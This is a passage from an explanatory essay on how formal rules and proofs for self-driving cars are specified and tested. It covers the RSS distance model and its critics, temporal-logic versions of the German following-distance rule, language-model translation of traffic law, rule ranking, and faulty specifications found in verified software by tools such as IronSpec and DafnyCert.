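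Mobileye's engineers want a compliant car never to be part of the cause of an accident, but they do not claim that it will never be in one. A car on a motorway with traffic on every side cannot stop the others from driving into it, and they remark that the only way to avoid such situations is to stay in the parking lot. For two cars in one lane, they prove that a car that always responds properly will not hit the car ahead, provided that the car ahead never brakes harder than *B* and never reverses. They also show that if all road users met these assumptions and responded properly, there would be no accidents.

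Here "cause" means responsibility. Under RSS, responsibility for a crash lies with a car that failed to respond properly, so a compliant car is free of responsibility partly by definition. The theorem does not establish that a court or a bereaved family would assign blame the same way. *On a Formal Model* calls RSS an interpretation of the law and describes the norms behind the duty of care as fluid and changing over time. Some of the parameters also reflect judgments about fault. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, for example, RSS requires harder braking from the one driving the wrong way.

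The need for a proof also influenced what RSS counts as correct driving. A car can check its duties towards each neighbouring car separately and then obey the strictest limit, which takes little computation. If the engineers added a duty to speed up slightly when another car approaches fast from behind, as a considerate driver might, the car could have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front. It would then have to consider all its neighbours together. The engineers use this example to explain why their proof depends so closely on their definitions.

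### Ice, hills and worn brakes

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, accept the formula for common situations but doubt that anyone can reliably supply its inputs. Weast was close to the project they criticize, since he worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye and supported the research.

Braking depends on the grip between tyres and road, and on a downhill slope gravity works against it. If the friction coefficient is 0.6, a car can brake at 5.9 m/s² on level ground but at only 4.9 m/s² on a 10% descent. With the other values from the example above, the required gap grows from 43 metres to 61. A bend reduces braking further, because the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car. Brakes also weaken when they overheat or get wet. The car in front may have better tyres than its manufacturer fitted, so *B* is uncertain too. The road surface may also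 differ between the two cars. Koopman and colleagues describe a lead car braking on a cleared track through snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

They calculated the required gap for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second under many combinations of braking ability. The gap is around 40 metres when both cars can brake well on a dry road, and 727 metres when the rear car is on ice and the front car can stop almost at once. A single setting that covered every case would have to be close to the larger figure, which nobody would tolerate in dry weather. With a smaller figure, the guarantee would fail in some of the conditions where people need it most.

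Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can give the wrong answer when the rear car has the better brakes, because it compares where the two cars stop and they can collide before then. Suppose both start at 30 metres per second, the front car brakes at 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8, with the same response time and acceleration as before. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero, because the rear car will stop well short of the front car's final position. But the rear car closes in by 0.9 metres while it is responding and by another 1.5 metres before the speeds match, so it needs a gap of 2.4 metres. The proof in *On a Formal Model* assumes that the rear car brakes less sharply than the front car, so the theorem still holds, but an engineer who put measured braking figures into the formula without noticing that assumption could get an unsafe answer. Koopman and colleagues supply a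 corrected version.

Other events break the assumptions outright. A boulder can fall on the lead car and stop it faster than any brakes could, or a lorry can shed a slippery load. There is also always some chance that a run of sensor readings will be badly wrong.

To handle varying road conditions, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing them into many small regions, such as dry level road or icy hill, and setting bounds for each. Engineers can then prove RSS within every region and let the car keep a short gap where conditions are good. The car must still infer which region it is in, and that inference is probabilistic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) similarly proves that, in a mathematical model of RSS, every controller that stays within the permitted limits avoids collisions. The remaining task is to detect on the road when the proof applies. Both proposals narrow the model gap but don't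 specify how cautious the car should be.

### Public parameters and good driving

RSS's designers answer part of this criticism well. They acknowledge that a front car might brake harder than *B*, but raising *B* to cover more of these cases also makes the car more defensive. In the extreme, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as already stationary, which would increase the gap in the worked example from 83 metres to 139. Since the parameters determine what drivers may assume about each other, *On a Formal Model* argues that regulation should set them, with different values for ice or snow if necessary. Koopman and colleagues also recommend involving government and standards bodies.

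Without public parameters, a driving system's assumptions are usually hidden. A neural network trained on human driving also keeps some following distance, but nobody can look up the braking it assumes or propose changing it from 6 to 5, as they could with a public parameter. Regulators often leave the number open too. A draft European requirement asked automated cars to leave "sufficient space" to the vehicle in front, and *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) had to supply a safe-distance formula to make it exact.

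But people debating the parameters can correct only what the formula already contains. Arguing over *b* can make the gap longer or shorter, but it won't show them that the formula has no term for a passenger's comfort or for the driver behind. A car that never leaves its parking space complies with the distance rule, and so does one that follows at the minimum gap and brakes at 6 m/s² each time the gap shrinks by a metre. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up on RSS, makes smoother driving possible by extending the safe distance to other braking patterns, but a company can comply without choosing a smooth one.

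In the single-lane model, a car could even brake hard on an open motorway for no reason. The front car may brake at any rate up to *B*, and if the car behind hits it, the car behind is at fault. Most drivers would call such braking bad driving, and German law forbids it in the same paragraph that tells drivers to keep their distance.

### The German distance rule in temporal logic

Section 4(1) of the StVO, Germany's road traffic regulations, says that the distance to a vehicle ahead must generally be large enough to stop behind it even if it suddenly brakes. To check a car's driving against such a rule, researchers often use temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. A few are enough here:

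- G φ means that φ holds at every moment from now on.
- F φ means that φ holds now or at some later moment.
- O φ means that φ holds now or held at some earlier moment.
- P φ means that φ held at the previous moment.

An interval limits the time span an operator covers, so O[0, 3 s] φ means that φ was true at some point in the last three seconds. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ⇒ stand for "not", "and" and "if … then".

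Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, a system that checks driving decisions suggested by a language model, use a simple version of the distance rule:

G(vehicle_ahead ⇒ safe_distance).

At every moment, if there is a vehicle ahead, the car keeps a safe distance from it. This would put a car in breach as soon as somebody squeezed in front of it. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, therefore add an exception:

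G(same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s](cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in) ⇒ safe_distance).

The expression "cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in" is true only at the moment a cut-in begins, because the other vehicle is cutting in now and was not just before. The whole formula requires a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last three seconds.

Maierhofer and colleagues reached this formula in four steps. They collected the relevant statutes, court decisions and legal advice, rewrote them as more exact sentences in ordinary language, defined the terms, and combined the terms into formulas. Lawyers can check the rewritten sentences without knowing formal logic. Most of the interpretation also happens during the rewriting, since the statute does not mention three seconds.

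### "Suddenly" and "generally"

Maierhofer and colleagues quantify the word "suddenly" in the StVO's rule on following distance, using a formula much like the one in RSS but without the acceleration term. They assume that the front vehicle brakes at 10.5 m/s² and that the following car responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 10 m/s². When both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second, the required distance is about 11 metres. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) applies the same sentence of the StVO as a three-second rule, which requires 90 metres at that speed. A car following at 40 metres would therefore meet the first requirement but not the second.

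The 11-metre reading is lenient, yet many drivers fail it. Maierhofer and colleagues tested their rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, mainly on German motorways, and only 62.92% kept the required distance throughout. The required distance rises steeply when the following vehicle is faster, which may explain some of the failures. Only 36.56% complied with all the rules tested. Some of the rest were surely breaking the law, but the comparison cannot show how many were driving in a way that a court or other road users would accept.

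"Generally" is harder to turn into logic because it refers to exceptions that the sentence does not list. Lin and colleagues' simplified formula omits it, while the fuller formula replaces it with the three-second allowance for cut-ins. A team led by Westhofen at the German Aerospace Center, working with a car maker, a law firm and a software company, instead wrote two versions of the rule, one to identify driving that certainly complies and one to identify driving that certainly does not (*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022).

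The legal experts had named driving in a convoy and moving off after a queue as exceptions. The version for certain compliance therefore requires a sufficient distance from every vehicle outside a convoy. The version for certain violation applies only outside a convoy and above 10 metres per second. A car pulling away from a queue at 8 metres per second, close behind the car in front, fails the test for certain compliance because its distance is too short, but it is too slow for a certain violation. The checker leaves this case undecided, which fairly reflects the word "generally", but a driving system still requires a definite result to act on.

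Westhofen and colleagues identified more than 160 rules in the StVO that matter for motorway driving and formalised 111 of them, which required over 600 terms. Fewer than 60 of these terms could not be completely defined, and about half of those were vague legal concepts. Because several rules can depend on one term, only 62% of the formalised rules were complete. The system should judge a situation lawful exactly when a legal expert would, and the team calls the difficulty of achieving this the congruence problem. They concluded from experience that perfect congruence is not possible for traffic rules. Even the term "vehicle" can cause a mismatch, since a perception system trained only on wheeled road traffic may not recognise a rail vehicle that a lawyer would include.

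Translating a written rule into a formula can also introduce mistakes. Maierhofer and colleagues' written rule against unnecessary braking allows for an obstacle in front of the car, but their formula considers only other vehicles. If there is no vehicle ahead, any braking harder than 2 m/s² counts as unnecessary. A car that brakes hard for a fallen branch, or for the thin pole that the lidar certificate misses, would violate the formula. This false rejection is dangerous if a planner follows the formula, because the car may then brake too gently to avoid the obstacle.

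The printed definition also has a logical slip. It defines unnecessary braking as "*if* the car is braking, *then* certain conditions hold", but it should be "the car is braking *and* those conditions hold". An if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a car cruising at a steady speed would count as braking unnecessarily. The software evidently did not follow the printed version, because 94.93% of the recorded vehicles passed this rule.

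### Translating the law with language models

Writing hundreds of definitions by hand is slow, so researchers usually begin with a small part of the traffic code, according to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025). Language models could do much of the work if their translations were reliable.

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 rules drawn from German court decisions about the solid white line. GPT-4.1, a model well behind the best of 2026, was asked to translate each rule into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. One method gave the model the plain text of the rule and 19 worked examples. Another gave it the rule rewritten in a restricted, more regular English, also with 19 examples. The researchers' own method used no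 examples and instead told the model to identify who may or must not do what, describe the road scene that the rule takes for granted, and only then write the logic. People judged whether each result ran and matched the rule.

| Method | Correct translations out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Restricted English with examples | 11 (55%) |
| Plain text with examples | 12 (60%) |
| Staged instructions | 15 (75%) |

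With only 20 rules, a lead of three or four is weak evidence that the staged method is better, and the errors are more informative. One rule concerns a lane for traffic "travelling straight ahead or turning left". The plain-text method turned "or" into "and", which would confine the rule to lanes marked for both directions. Another rule bans drivers from beginning to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. All three methods failed to connect the ban with the narrow lane. Either error can produce a program that runs normally but gives the wrong legal answer.

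Comparing the three translations would not have helped much. All the methods failed on the same three rules. A program that could recognise equivalent translations and take the majority would have got 14 rules right, one fewer than the staged method alone.

Some correct translations are still too vague to be of much use to a car. The model often produced a condition called "safe_distance" without defining it in metres. One of the 20 rules allows a driver to cross a solid line "only in exceptional cases", and the judges marked two translations of it as correct. A faithful translation of a vague rule is also vague, so somebody has to define the exceptions before a checker can use it.

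Models make similar errors outside traffic law. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports how six language models translated 15 loosely worded requirements. Their first attempts were right about 75% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 17% to 100% depending on the requirement. With five attempts, every model translated 12 of the requirements correctly at least once, but only a third of the models did so for the hardest one. Repeated attempts therefore help with most requirements, if someone can tell which attempt is right.

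To judge whether a translation is correct, researchers need something to compare it with. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) defines a correct translation of a robot's instructions as one that allows exactly the same sequences of events as the formula the user intended. The paper's translator builds the formula by answering questions from a fixed set of possible answers, so the formula is always valid logic, but it can still have the wrong meaning. For example, if a user tells the robot to stay out of parking lot 2 and the translator selects lot 3, the formula is valid but the robot may drive into lot 2.

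In such experiments, the intended formula comes with the test data. Section 4(1) of the StVO has no agreed formula, as the readings of 11 and 90 metres show. Better models should lower the error rates and may also be good at listing the possible readings of a law, but they cannot look up the right number for "suddenly" if the legislature never chose one.

### Ranking the rules

Even well-written rules can conflict. In one of Lin and colleagues' simulations, a car approached a junction at 7.7 metres per second, too close to the vehicle ahead. It could restore a safe distance only by braking harder than the rule on unnecessary braking allowed. No action satisfied every rule, so the system switched to an emergency plan and stopped the car.

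A rulebook deals with conflicts by ranking the rules, so that a car may break a less important one to keep a more important one. RSS contains such a ranking. Mobileye explains that the fifth RSS rule allows a car to swerve across lane markings to avoid a sudden obstacle, as long as this doesn't cause a different crash. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, by Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), applies a ranking to a whole planned path. The ranking is lexicographic, which means the planner compares two paths on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

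Suppose a vehicle has stopped in a car's lane, next to a solid white line, and the oncoming lane is empty. The car has four options:

| Option | Collision | Crosses the solid line | Gets past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past within the lane | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cross, pass and return | No | Briefly | Yes |
| Cross, pass and stay in the oncoming lane | No | For a long time | Yes |
| Wait behind | No | No | No |

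If the ranking is "avoid collisions, then respect the line, then make progress", the first rule eliminates squeezing past. Of the remaining options, only waiting avoids crossing the line, so the car waits, for hours if necessary. If progress ranks above the line, the progress rule eliminates waiting, and the car passes and returns because this breaks the line rule for the shortest time. Halder and colleagues' planner makes a comparable choice around a broken-down vehicle. It selects a path that satisfies F(back_in_lane), meaning that the car eventually returns to its lane, over one that gets slightly farther but never returns.

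A checker could certify that the car obeyed either ranking, but the certificate would not show whether people wanted the car to wait or to pass. Ranking progress above the line amounts to claiming that people would rather see a car cross a solid line than block the road.

That claim is true in some situations and false in others. One of the German rules in Zin and colleagues' set forbids drivers to cross a solid line to overtake a vehicle that has stopped to turn left and is waiting for oncoming traffic. Another allows crossing only in exceptional cases, and many people would count a breakdown as one. If a breakdown is an exception, the car should pass a broken-down van but wait behind one waiting to turn left, even though both are stationary in the same lane beside the same line. No fixed order of the three rules gives the right answer for both vans, so the designers must add a condition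 that distinguishes them. They must then decide whether hazard lights are enough, or how long a van must stand still before it counts as broken down.

A strict ranking can also produce odd results, because no improvement on a lower rule can make up for the smallest loss on a higher one. If distance from the stopped van ranks above the line rule, the car should move farther into the oncoming lane to gain one more centimetre of clearance. Halder and colleagues' method avoids some of this by rounding each violation to a step on a scale, so that small differences count as ties. The planner can then combine the steps into one number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. But someone has to choose the step size, and that choice can affect which path the planner picks.

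Designers do not have to rank every pair of rules. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tests based on 19 formal driving objectives, allows some pairs to remain unranked. This avoids inventing a priority when nobody has decided which rule matters more, but it can leave a planner with two options that it cannot compare. To score a drive, *ScenicRules* gives each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it, and adds up the weights of the broken rules. Breaking a rule therefore always carries a larger penalty than breaking all the rules below it. The weights also rank pairs that the designers left unranked. For example, a rule with three others below it has a weight of 8, and an unrelated rule with one below it has a weight of 2, even if nobody said that the first was more important.

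How designers measure a violation can matter as much as the ranking. Chang and colleagues offer two measures for the same rule against driving too close to other vehicles, one based on the worst moment and one on the total over time. Suppose one car comes half a metre too close to a lorry once, while another is a tenth of a metre too close at ten successive moments. The second car does better on the worst moment (0.1 metres against 0.5) but worse on the total (1.0 against 0.5).

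Real cars already make trade-offs that people might rank differently. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane, almost into oncoming traffic, when a scooter rider fell in front of it. Few people would object to putting the rider's safety above staying in the lane. They also describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Hardly anyone would write that ranking down as a general rule, but many drivers would do the same on an empty road with a deep puddle. Chang and colleagues compared their own rulebook with a public dataset of human preferences between driving paths and report that the two agree well.

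## Testing whether a criterion is the right one

Chang and colleagues could test their rulebook against people's preferences because a dataset of those preferences existed. Most new criteria have no such dataset, so engineers have to look for faults in other ways. Researchers who verify software have had to do the same, because they have repeatedly found sound proofs of the wrong property.

### Wrong specifications in verified software

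IronFleet is a verified system that makes several computers act as one. Networks lose messages, so a computer that gets no reply sends its request again. The system should still carry out the request only once, or it might make a bank transfer twice. IronFleet's code discarded repeated requests, but its specification did not require this. As Silva, Amaral and colleagues recount in *DafnyCert* (2026), Fonseca and colleagues exposed the omission in 2017 with a small patch that stopped the code from discarding repeats. The patched program still passed verification, even though it could carry out the same request twice.

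The fault had harmed nobody until then, because the program did more than its specification required. The same can happen with a driving system. Its planner may leave cyclists 1.5 metres of room although the criterion requires only one, and an update that removes the extra half-metre will pass every check.

In *IronSpec* (2024), Goldweber, Yu and colleagues found ten such faults in six open-source verified systems, with at least one in each. The developers confirmed all ten.

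| System | Purpose | Faults | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| QBFT | Agreeing on the next block of a blockchain | 3 | Attackers were too restricted in one respect and too free in another, and the rules for creating a block were too loose |
| TrueSat | Deciding whether a logical formula can be true | 2 | One part of the program could ignore its input |
| AWS Encryption SDK | Encrypting data | 2 | Encryption and decryption could both return a single zero byte, whatever the input |
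| Eth2.0 | Specifying the Ethereum network | 1 | Part of an output was unconstrained |
| Distributed Validator | Letting a group of computers vote as one on Ethereum | 1 | The rules on what an attacker could vote for were too loose |
| daisy-nfsd | Storing files | 1 | The server could answer requests with an error every time |

In at least five of the ten cases, the program seemed to be correct and only the specification was faulty. The QBFT faults were harder to find because they partly cancelled out. The proof assumed that attackers could not pass on certain signed approvals they had received. When the researchers removed that unrealistic restriction, the proof of safety failed, because another fault let attackers use honest computers' approvals that they had never received. These faults were a model gap, even though they were in a specification file, because a description of the attacker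 is an assumption about conditions of use. A pair of errors could stay hidden in the same way in a driving proof that overestimated how hard both cars can brake, since the error about the car's own brakes makes the required gap too short and the error about the car ahead makes it too long.

AI coding agents have produced similar cases. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how agents wrote and verified security software, including FrodoKEM, a method of exchanging secret keys meant to withstand quantum computers. One step of FrodoKEM packs the bits of a message into a list of numbers. The agent's code always put two bits in each number, which is right only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM. Every proof passed, and so did the published test cases for the smallest version. The error was discovered only when the test cases for the larger versions failed.

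The FrodoKEM proof established only that the code would run without errors such as reading outside a list. Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the requirement that the code compute what the standard defines was missing from the specification, not misstated. The same was true of an agent's program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections. The program put two items in the wrong order when deriving the encryption keys, yet it passed every proof and completed the opening exchange. It failed on the first encrypted message to OpenSSH, a separately written SSH program.

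In both cases, the right answer came from outside the proof. Cryptographic standards come with worked examples, and two programs that follow the same standard have to work together. There is no published answer for how a car should pass a parked van.

Specification faults are not the most common problem in verified software. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems, and only two were in specifications. The other 14 were in the verification tools or in unverified code around the proved part. Better tools and wider proofs can remove those 14, but neither would help with the two specification bugs.

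### Weak, strong, vacuous and infeasible specifications

Silva and colleagues classify specifications by how many outputs they allow. As with certifying algorithms, φ(*x*) is the precondition and ψ(*x*, *y*) is the postcondition. A(*x*) is the set of outputs *y* that satisfy ψ(*x*, *y*).

| Type | Definition | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | At least one input satisfies φ, and A(*x*) has exactly one member for each such input | While the car waits at a red light, its commanded speed is zero |
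| Weak | A(*x*) has more than one member for some input that satisfies φ | Stay at least 42 metres behind the vehicle ahead |
| Vacuous | No input satisfies φ | A rule for motorways with a speed limit below zero |
| Infeasible | A(*x*) is empty for some input that satisfies φ | Restore a safe gap without braking hard, when only hard braking would restore it |

The same specification can be weak for one input and infeasible for another. Driving rules are probably often both, since they permit many actions in light traffic and none in a few tight spots, such as the junction in Lin and colleagues' simulation.

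Vacuity is easier to overlook than infeasibility, because everything passes a vacuous criterion, whereas an infeasible one usually leaves the planner unable to find a permitted action. The simple version of the German distance rule was G(vehicle_ahead ⇒ safe_distance). If a programming error made "vehicle_ahead" false at every moment, every drive would satisfy the formula, including one that ended in a rear-end collision. Goldweber and colleagues report that in January 2022 Notional Finance found a flaw in its program for handling money on a blockchain that could let someone spend the same funds twice. The program had been verified, but part of the specification was vacuous.

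An engineer can test for vacuity by having the prover try to derive a false statement, such as 0 = 1, from the specification's assumptions. If the prover succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other, so no real situation can meet them. If it fails, the assumptions are probably consistent, though the prover may have missed a contradiction.

### How DafnyCert works

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in prover. A programmer writes a specification for each method (a unit of code), and the prover checks that the code satisfies it. Silva and colleagues built DafnyCert, a tool that tests the specification itself and produces a certificate showing that it is strong or weak. Like the lidar certificate, this certificate doesn't require trust in whatever produced it, but it is evidence about a criterion rather than an action.

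The tool works in five steps:

1. It writes a short program that calls the method twice with the same input and claims that the two results are equal. Dafny knows nothing about a called method except its specification, so it can prove the claim only if the specification allows a single output. If the proof succeeds, the specification is strong.
2. If the proof fails, the tool generates up to 200 inputs that satisfy the precondition and records what the original method returns for each.
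3. It makes altered copies of the method, for instance by adding one to a result or swapping two items in a list. It then asks Dafny whether each copy still satisfies the unchanged specification.
4. It runs the copies that pass on the recorded inputs. If a copy returns a different output from the original, the specification allows at least two outputs and is weak.
5. A separate validator confirms that the certificate leaves the specification unchanged and adds no unproved assumptions, and then repeats the proofs and runs.

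One method in the study calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, given the heights of the existing rungs and the longest step the climber can take. The specification requires only that the answer is not negative. DafnyCert replaced the entire method with an instruction to return 0, and Dafny verified it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0. The certificate consists of the replacement and that input. The benchmark that included the method had labelled this specification strong.

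Even a change as crude as replacing the whole method with default values such as zero exposed 69% of a sample of 431 weak specifications. An equivalent test for driving criteria is whether a car that never moves would pass, and such a car does pass the distance rule in RSS.

### Results on 3,910 methods

Silva and colleagues applied the tool to 3,910 verified methods from two public benchmarks and obtained certificates for 3,570 of them (91.3%). They completed four of the others by hand, and an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 5 completed the remaining 336 for about $90. The validator checked the agent's certificates like any others, so nobody had to trust the agent. In total, 587 specifications were strong and 3,323 were weak.

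The 85% figure can't be generalized to specifications in use, because the methods are small exercises and, in the larger benchmark, VeriEquivBench, a language model wrote one deliberately strong and one deliberately weak specification for each problem. A more revealing result is that DafnyCert's verdict differed from the benchmark's label for 638 methods, or 16.3%.

Some of these 638 labels were not mistakes. VeriEquivBench labels whole files, and a file labelled weak can contain several methods, some with strong specifications. This accounts for 215 of the disagreements. The files with a single method give a fairer comparison:

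| Benchmark label | Methods | Certified as the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 359 | 252 (70.2%) |
| Weak | 1,175 | 88 (7.5%) |

More than half of the benchmark's "strong" labels were wrong. Two of the researchers also read ten of the 88 specifications that had moved from weak to strong. All ten matched the task, so their original "weak" labels were wrong too.

People wrote the labels in the other benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, and did much better. They disagreed with the certificates on only 20 of 218 methods, and in 19 of those they had called a weak specification strong.

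### When a specification is strong and wrong

In the twentieth case, human annotators had labelled a specification weak, but DafnyCert certified it as strong. The researchers compared the specification with the written task and found that it allowed only one behaviour, but not the one the task described. Both the label and the certificate were correct. As Silva and colleagues point out, the annotators were judging whether the specification captured the task, whereas the certificates depend only on the specification.

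A driving rule can easily be strong but wrong. "At every junction, turn left" leaves no choice, but it would be useless for reaching a chosen destination.

The opposite problem matters more for cars. A criterion for passing a parked van has to allow many paths, because people would accept many. DafnyCert's test would classify such a criterion as weak if it found two permitted paths, one leaving a metre between the car and the van and the other leaving 1.2 metres. That result would be correct but not useful. A strong criterion would have to permit only one exact path, so it would wrongly reject nearly all acceptable driving.

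DafnyCert searches for an output that the specification allows but the original program does not produce. To test a driving criterion, engineers need to search instead for a behaviour that the criterion allows but a person rejects. A program can find behaviours that the criterion allows, but a person has to judge them because there is no original program to compare them with. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, explains that no algorithm can take over this judgement because the specification is formal, while the intention behind it exists only in ordinary language.

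The result is also one-sided, as it is in Dafny. Finding one bad manoeuvre that the rule permits shows that the rule has a fault, but finding only good ones doesn't rule out a fault in cases that weren't tested.

### Searching for bad driving that a rule allows

*STL Debugger* is a tool for this kind of search. The user writes a formula, and the tool generates example movements that satisfy it and plots or animates them. If an example is not what the user meant, the user revises the formula and tries again. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes how researchers used the tool to write formulas for the dangerous traffic situations in ISO 34502, a standard on testing automated driving. The researchers report that the tool helped them even though they were trained in logic, but they base this on their own experience and give no count of the errors it caught.

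Maierhofer and colleagues' formula for the German distance rule shows how such a search could go. It excuses a car from keeping its distance for three seconds after another vehicle begins to cut in. Suppose a lorry cuts in eight metres ahead of a car, at the same speed, and leaves the lane again for an exit 2.5 seconds later. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, it closes the gap by

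½ × 2 × 2.5² = 6.25 metres

and ends up 1.75 metres behind the lorry. The formula holds throughout, because the lorry has gone before the three seconds are over. Hardly anyone watching an animation of this would accept it.

The obvious repair, forbidding the car to accelerate during the three seconds, isn't enough. A second search would find a lorry that brakes at 2 m/s² while the car keeps its speed, which leaves the same 1.75 metres. Requiring the car to brake until the gap is safe would rule out this false acceptance, but it would introduce a false rejection. A car would fail for not braking behind a lorry that is already pulling away, although most drivers wouldn't brake there either.

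Engineers cannot find false rejections by looking only at the behaviour a rule permits, so they also need examples of good driving that the rule forbids. Recordings of real traffic are one source. In Maierhofer and colleagues' data, more than a third of the vehicles broke the distance rule at some point. A reviewer could watch those moments and separate the dangerous ones from those where the rule is too strict.

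Goldweber and colleagues offer two further ways to choose examples. In the first, which resembles ordinary software testing, the engineer picks a specific case, predicts whether the specification should accept it, and checks the prediction with the prover. For instance, the engineer expects a sorting specification to reject the output [42, 500] for the input [42, 1, 500], but a specification that checks only the order accepts it. This kind of test would have exposed the gap in the lidar certificate if someone had thought to place a thin pole in the lane and predict a rejection.

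The researchers wrote 21 such cases for a sorting specification and ran them against ten faulty versions of it. Together the cases exposed all ten faults, though two were too simple to expose any. Some faults appeared only in cases the specification should reject, and others only in cases it should accept. A set of driving tests made up entirely of crashes would therefore miss rules that are too strict.

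The second way, mutation testing, can find cases that nobody thought of. IronSpec alters the specification and keeps the program, the reverse of what DafnyCert does. IronSpec makes one small change at a time, for example from "at most" to "less than", and discards any change that only loosens the specification. If the program still satisfies a stricter version, the original allowed something that the program never does. The developer then only has to decide whether anyone wants what the original allows and the stricter version forbids.

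This gives reviewers short, specific questions. For example, changing the three seconds in the distance formula to two would leave a reviewer with one kind of case to consider, in which a car is still too close between two and three seconds after a cut-in. If the company's planner always restores the gap within two seconds, it doesn't need the extra second the formula allows, and the reviewer can ask whether anyone else does. In IronSpec's trials, 61 altered specifications survived all the automatic filters, and 13 of them were false alarms because the developers had intended the looser version. The researchers had not built the file server daisy-nfsd, but they found and confirmed its fault in one to two hours.

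For a car, the quality of the search also depends on what the simulated world contains. If the tool generates lorries but no cyclists, a reviewer will never see from it how the rule treats a cyclist.

### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

Companies could have people read the formulas instead of examples if people were good at reading formulas. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this ability in 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a small grid on which a blue team had to reach a flag and carry it home without running into stationary red players. They also saw a specification that limited the blue team's plans, and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win the game.

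There were three possible answers:

- The specification is valid.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because some plan that satisfies it lets blue lose.

The second answer describes an infeasible specification. The third describes a false acceptance, which is the fault a reviewer of driving rules most needs to notice.

Each participant judged 30 specifications chosen at random from 60. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would give about 33%. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so approving every one without reading it would have scored about 50%.

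People did lean towards approval. Most of their judgments were right for valid specifications but wrong for specifications that allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped after finding one winning plan, although the question was about all the plans.

The researchers had expected the format to matter. In each case, a participant saw the raw formula, a translation into indented English, or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. Although a study of this size could miss a modest effect, the result suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main difficulty. The English version spells out what each condition means, but the reader still has to work out everything that the conditions together allow.

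Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, though their scores varied widely. They were also highly confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. A company therefore can't rely on its experts' confidence to identify which of their answers are wrong.

Earlier studies give some support to these findings. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues, who had asked students and researchers trained in temporal logic whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula. Those participants did better overall, but they too had more trouble when the right answer was no. Vinter found a similar tendency among computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. Of 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called such formulas easy to understand, none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

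### From the grid to the road

Siu and colleagues rightly decline to apply their figures to real robot validation. Their participants were new to the task and earned 67 cents for each correct answer. Engineers who review a car's rules have weeks, simulators, colleagues and a strong reason to avoid mistakes, any of which could raise accuracy above 45%.

Other differences suggest that reviewing a driving specification would be harder than the task in the experiment. The experiment's specifications contained 17 to 49 symbols, while Westhofen and colleagues' formal version of the German motorway rules needed more than 600 terms. The red players in the experiment also stood still, whereas other drivers move. Knowing the subject may also help less than one would hope. In Vinter's experiments, when a formula mentioned familiar things, people started to reason from what they knew about those things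 instead of from what the formula stated. A reviewer who reads "safe_distance" may well picture a safe distance, regardless of how the specification defines the term.

We can therefore infer very little about car companies from the accuracy figure. The tendency to approve is better supported, because it appears across languages and tasks, and in trained people as well as beginners. The Dafny-Synthesis annotators made almost all their errors in the same direction, although they were reading ordinary program specifications.

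A review can allow for this leaning. Siu and colleagues propose showing people example plans next to a specification, and asking them which of several specifications is valid instead of whether one is. For a distance rule, a reviewer might watch the car narrow its gap behind the lorry to 1.75 metres and say whether that was acceptable. The reviewer doesn't need formal logic or have to imagine every case, because the search has already found a suspicious one. This seems much easier than reading formulas for driving rules, though these studies did not compare the two. It also moves some of the responsibility to whoever chooses the examples.

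### Cheaper proofs and what they cover

Proving properties of software now takes much less work. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

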